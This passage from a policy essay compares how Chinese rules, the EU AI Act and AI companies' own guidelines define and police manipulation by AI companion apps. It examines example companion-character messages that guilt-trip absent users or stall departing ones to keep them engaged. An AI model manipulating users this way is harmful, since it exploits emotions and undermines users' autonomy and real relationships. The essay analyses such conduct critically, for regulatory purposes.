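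China regulates the relationship between users and AI more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also provide that kind of interaction.

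A Japanese translation of the full text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how many kinds of rule it combines:

- **Emotional dependence (Article 8):** providers must not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
- **Manipulation (Article 8):** providers must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.
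- **Aims (Article 10):** providers must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.
- **Minors (Article 14):** providers must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under age.
- **Reminders (Article 18):** providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated to anyone who seems to be becoming dependent.
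- **Leaving (Article 19):** when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not hold her up by continuing the conversation.

The rule on leaving would be the easiest to apply to the farewell messages that De Freitas studied. A user who types that she is logging off has arguably asked to leave. If the character replies "No, you're not going" or "I want to say one more thing", an investigator could apply the rule without knowing whether the reply works through guilt, curiosity or politeness.

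The rule on emotional dependence is much harder to apply because it appears to require proof that the provider catered excessively to the user, that this made her dependent, and that her relationships suffered as a result. Geopolitechs warned in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* that the draft's provisions on dependence would be hard to turn into concrete compliance measures. Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final rules still define key concepts poorly and should take users' mental condition into account when identifying vulnerable groups.

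The fines are small, reaching 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut down the service is a much greater threat.

### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies also publish their own rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency". The word "otherwise" implies that exploiting a weakness is one way of bypassing someone's reason, so Anthropic doesn't need a separate theory, evolutionary or not, of what makes something a weakness. Claude may appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's view that fear should be in proportion to the danger. As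 a practical check, Anthropic says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Anthropic also accepts that users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is a form of hypothetical consent.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. It gives as examples hiding relevant facts and "psychological manipulation", which it doesn't define. An update in October 2025 also discouraged behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The ban on steering mainly concerns users' rational agency, while the update concerns outcomes.

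Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies AI capabilities that would require extra safeguards. The September 2025 version includes models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm on a large scale. This test is based on outcomes, and its threshold is so high that a chatbot that pressures one lonely user would fall far below it. In their persuasion experiments, by contrast, the company's researchers defined manipulation by its effect on people's reasoning.

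The companies have an advantage over regulators because they hold the training records that show why a model behaves as it does. But each company also judges whether its own model has broken the rules.

The table shows which tests each text uses and what would decide most cases:

| Text | Tests it combines | What would decide most cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, point (a) | Rational agency and outcome, with some room for consent | Whether significant harm is likely |
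| EU AI Act, point (b) | Mainly outcome | Whether the person belongs to a protected group and significant harm is likely |
| New York and California laws | Consent, and outcome for self-harm | Whether the operator gave the notices and had a suicide procedure |
| China, emotional dependence | Outcome | Whether the user's relationships suffered |
| China, manipulation | Rational agency and outcome | Whether the decision was unreasonable and harmed her interests |
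| China, leaving | Consent | Whether she asked to leave and the service continued |
| Anthropic's constitution | Rational agency, with some hypothetical consent | Whether the technique bypassed her reason |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Rational agency and outcome | Whether the model was pursuing its own agenda or encouraging reliance |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Outcome | Whether the model could cause severe harm on a large scale |

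China's ban on making addiction a goal also resembles the fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test, because both concern why a product works as it does. A breach would be hard to prove if a company's documents mentioned only "retention".

### Investigating a reminder message

Suppose a woman hasn't opened her companion app for two days. At nine in the evening, the app sends her a notification: "It's so quiet without you. Did I do something wrong?" She opens the app and talks to the character for 40 minutes.

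China's rule on leaving doesn't cover this message, because she had already left. To use Article 5 of the AI Act, a European authority would have to show that messages like this one are likely to cause significant harm. A legislator could write a rule in evolutionary terms aimed at such messages, for example by forbidding companies to send any message that meets the four conditions of the evolved-mechanism test. An investigator would then have to prove each condition.

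**The message engaged a particular drive.** The investigator could compare the plea with a neutral reminder, such as "You have a new message", sent to a random half of users. If more people returned after the plea, that would show that it works, but not why. They might have felt attached, protective, guilty or curious, or just thought it rude not to answer. The farewell experiments did not establish which of these reasons brought people back.

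The investigator would have to show that natural selection kept the drive because of a known effect. Both sides would call expert witnesses. The company's expert could cite Smith's matching problem, and would only have to make the investigator's account look doubtful.

**The message did not serve that function.** If attachment evolved to keep people close to a protector, nothing the app sends can serve that function. Even a neutral reminder would break the rule if it appealed to the user's attachment, so the rule would threaten the whole product, not only the plea. If attachment also evolved to calm people, and the woman felt calmer after talking, the plea may be lawful. The investigator could more easily distinguish the plea from the neutral reminder by arguing that the plea exploits the urge to care for a child, but the farewell experiments gave that explanation little support.

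**The company chose the message for its effect.** This is the easiest part to prove for an investigator who can demand documents. Companies often test several versions of a notification and keep the one that brings the most people back, and the results would be in their records.

Alternatively, legislators could list banned designs. One entry might forbid companion apps from sending notifications that suggest the app's character is lonely, hurt or in need because the user is away. An investigator would have to show that the product is a companion app, that it sent the notification, and that the wording fits the description. She could open an account on a test phone, leave the app unused for two days and take a screenshot of any such notification. She wouldn't need an expert on attachment, the company's records or a user who had come to harm.

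European consumer law already works partly this way. Since 2005, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has listed practices that are always unfair. One is telling customers that the seller's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. The directive bans this guilt trip without relying on a theory of guilt.

A list has weaknesses too. The company could replace the plea with "You'll never guess what happened to me today", which the entry doesn't cover. The new message might work better, since the promise of "one more thing" was the most effective farewell. The entry would also ban the plea for a user who had asked for a melodramatic character and enjoyed it. Legislators would still need a reason to list a design. They might ask users whether they want such notifications, or test whether the messages override people's evening plans. But they would have to justify each entry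 only once, whereas the evolutionary rule would require investigators to make the case again for every message.

Legislators can also combine a list with a general prohibition, as the consumer directive does. The general prohibition could cover the company's new wording, but the investigator would then have to show that the wording was likely to change an average consumer's decision.
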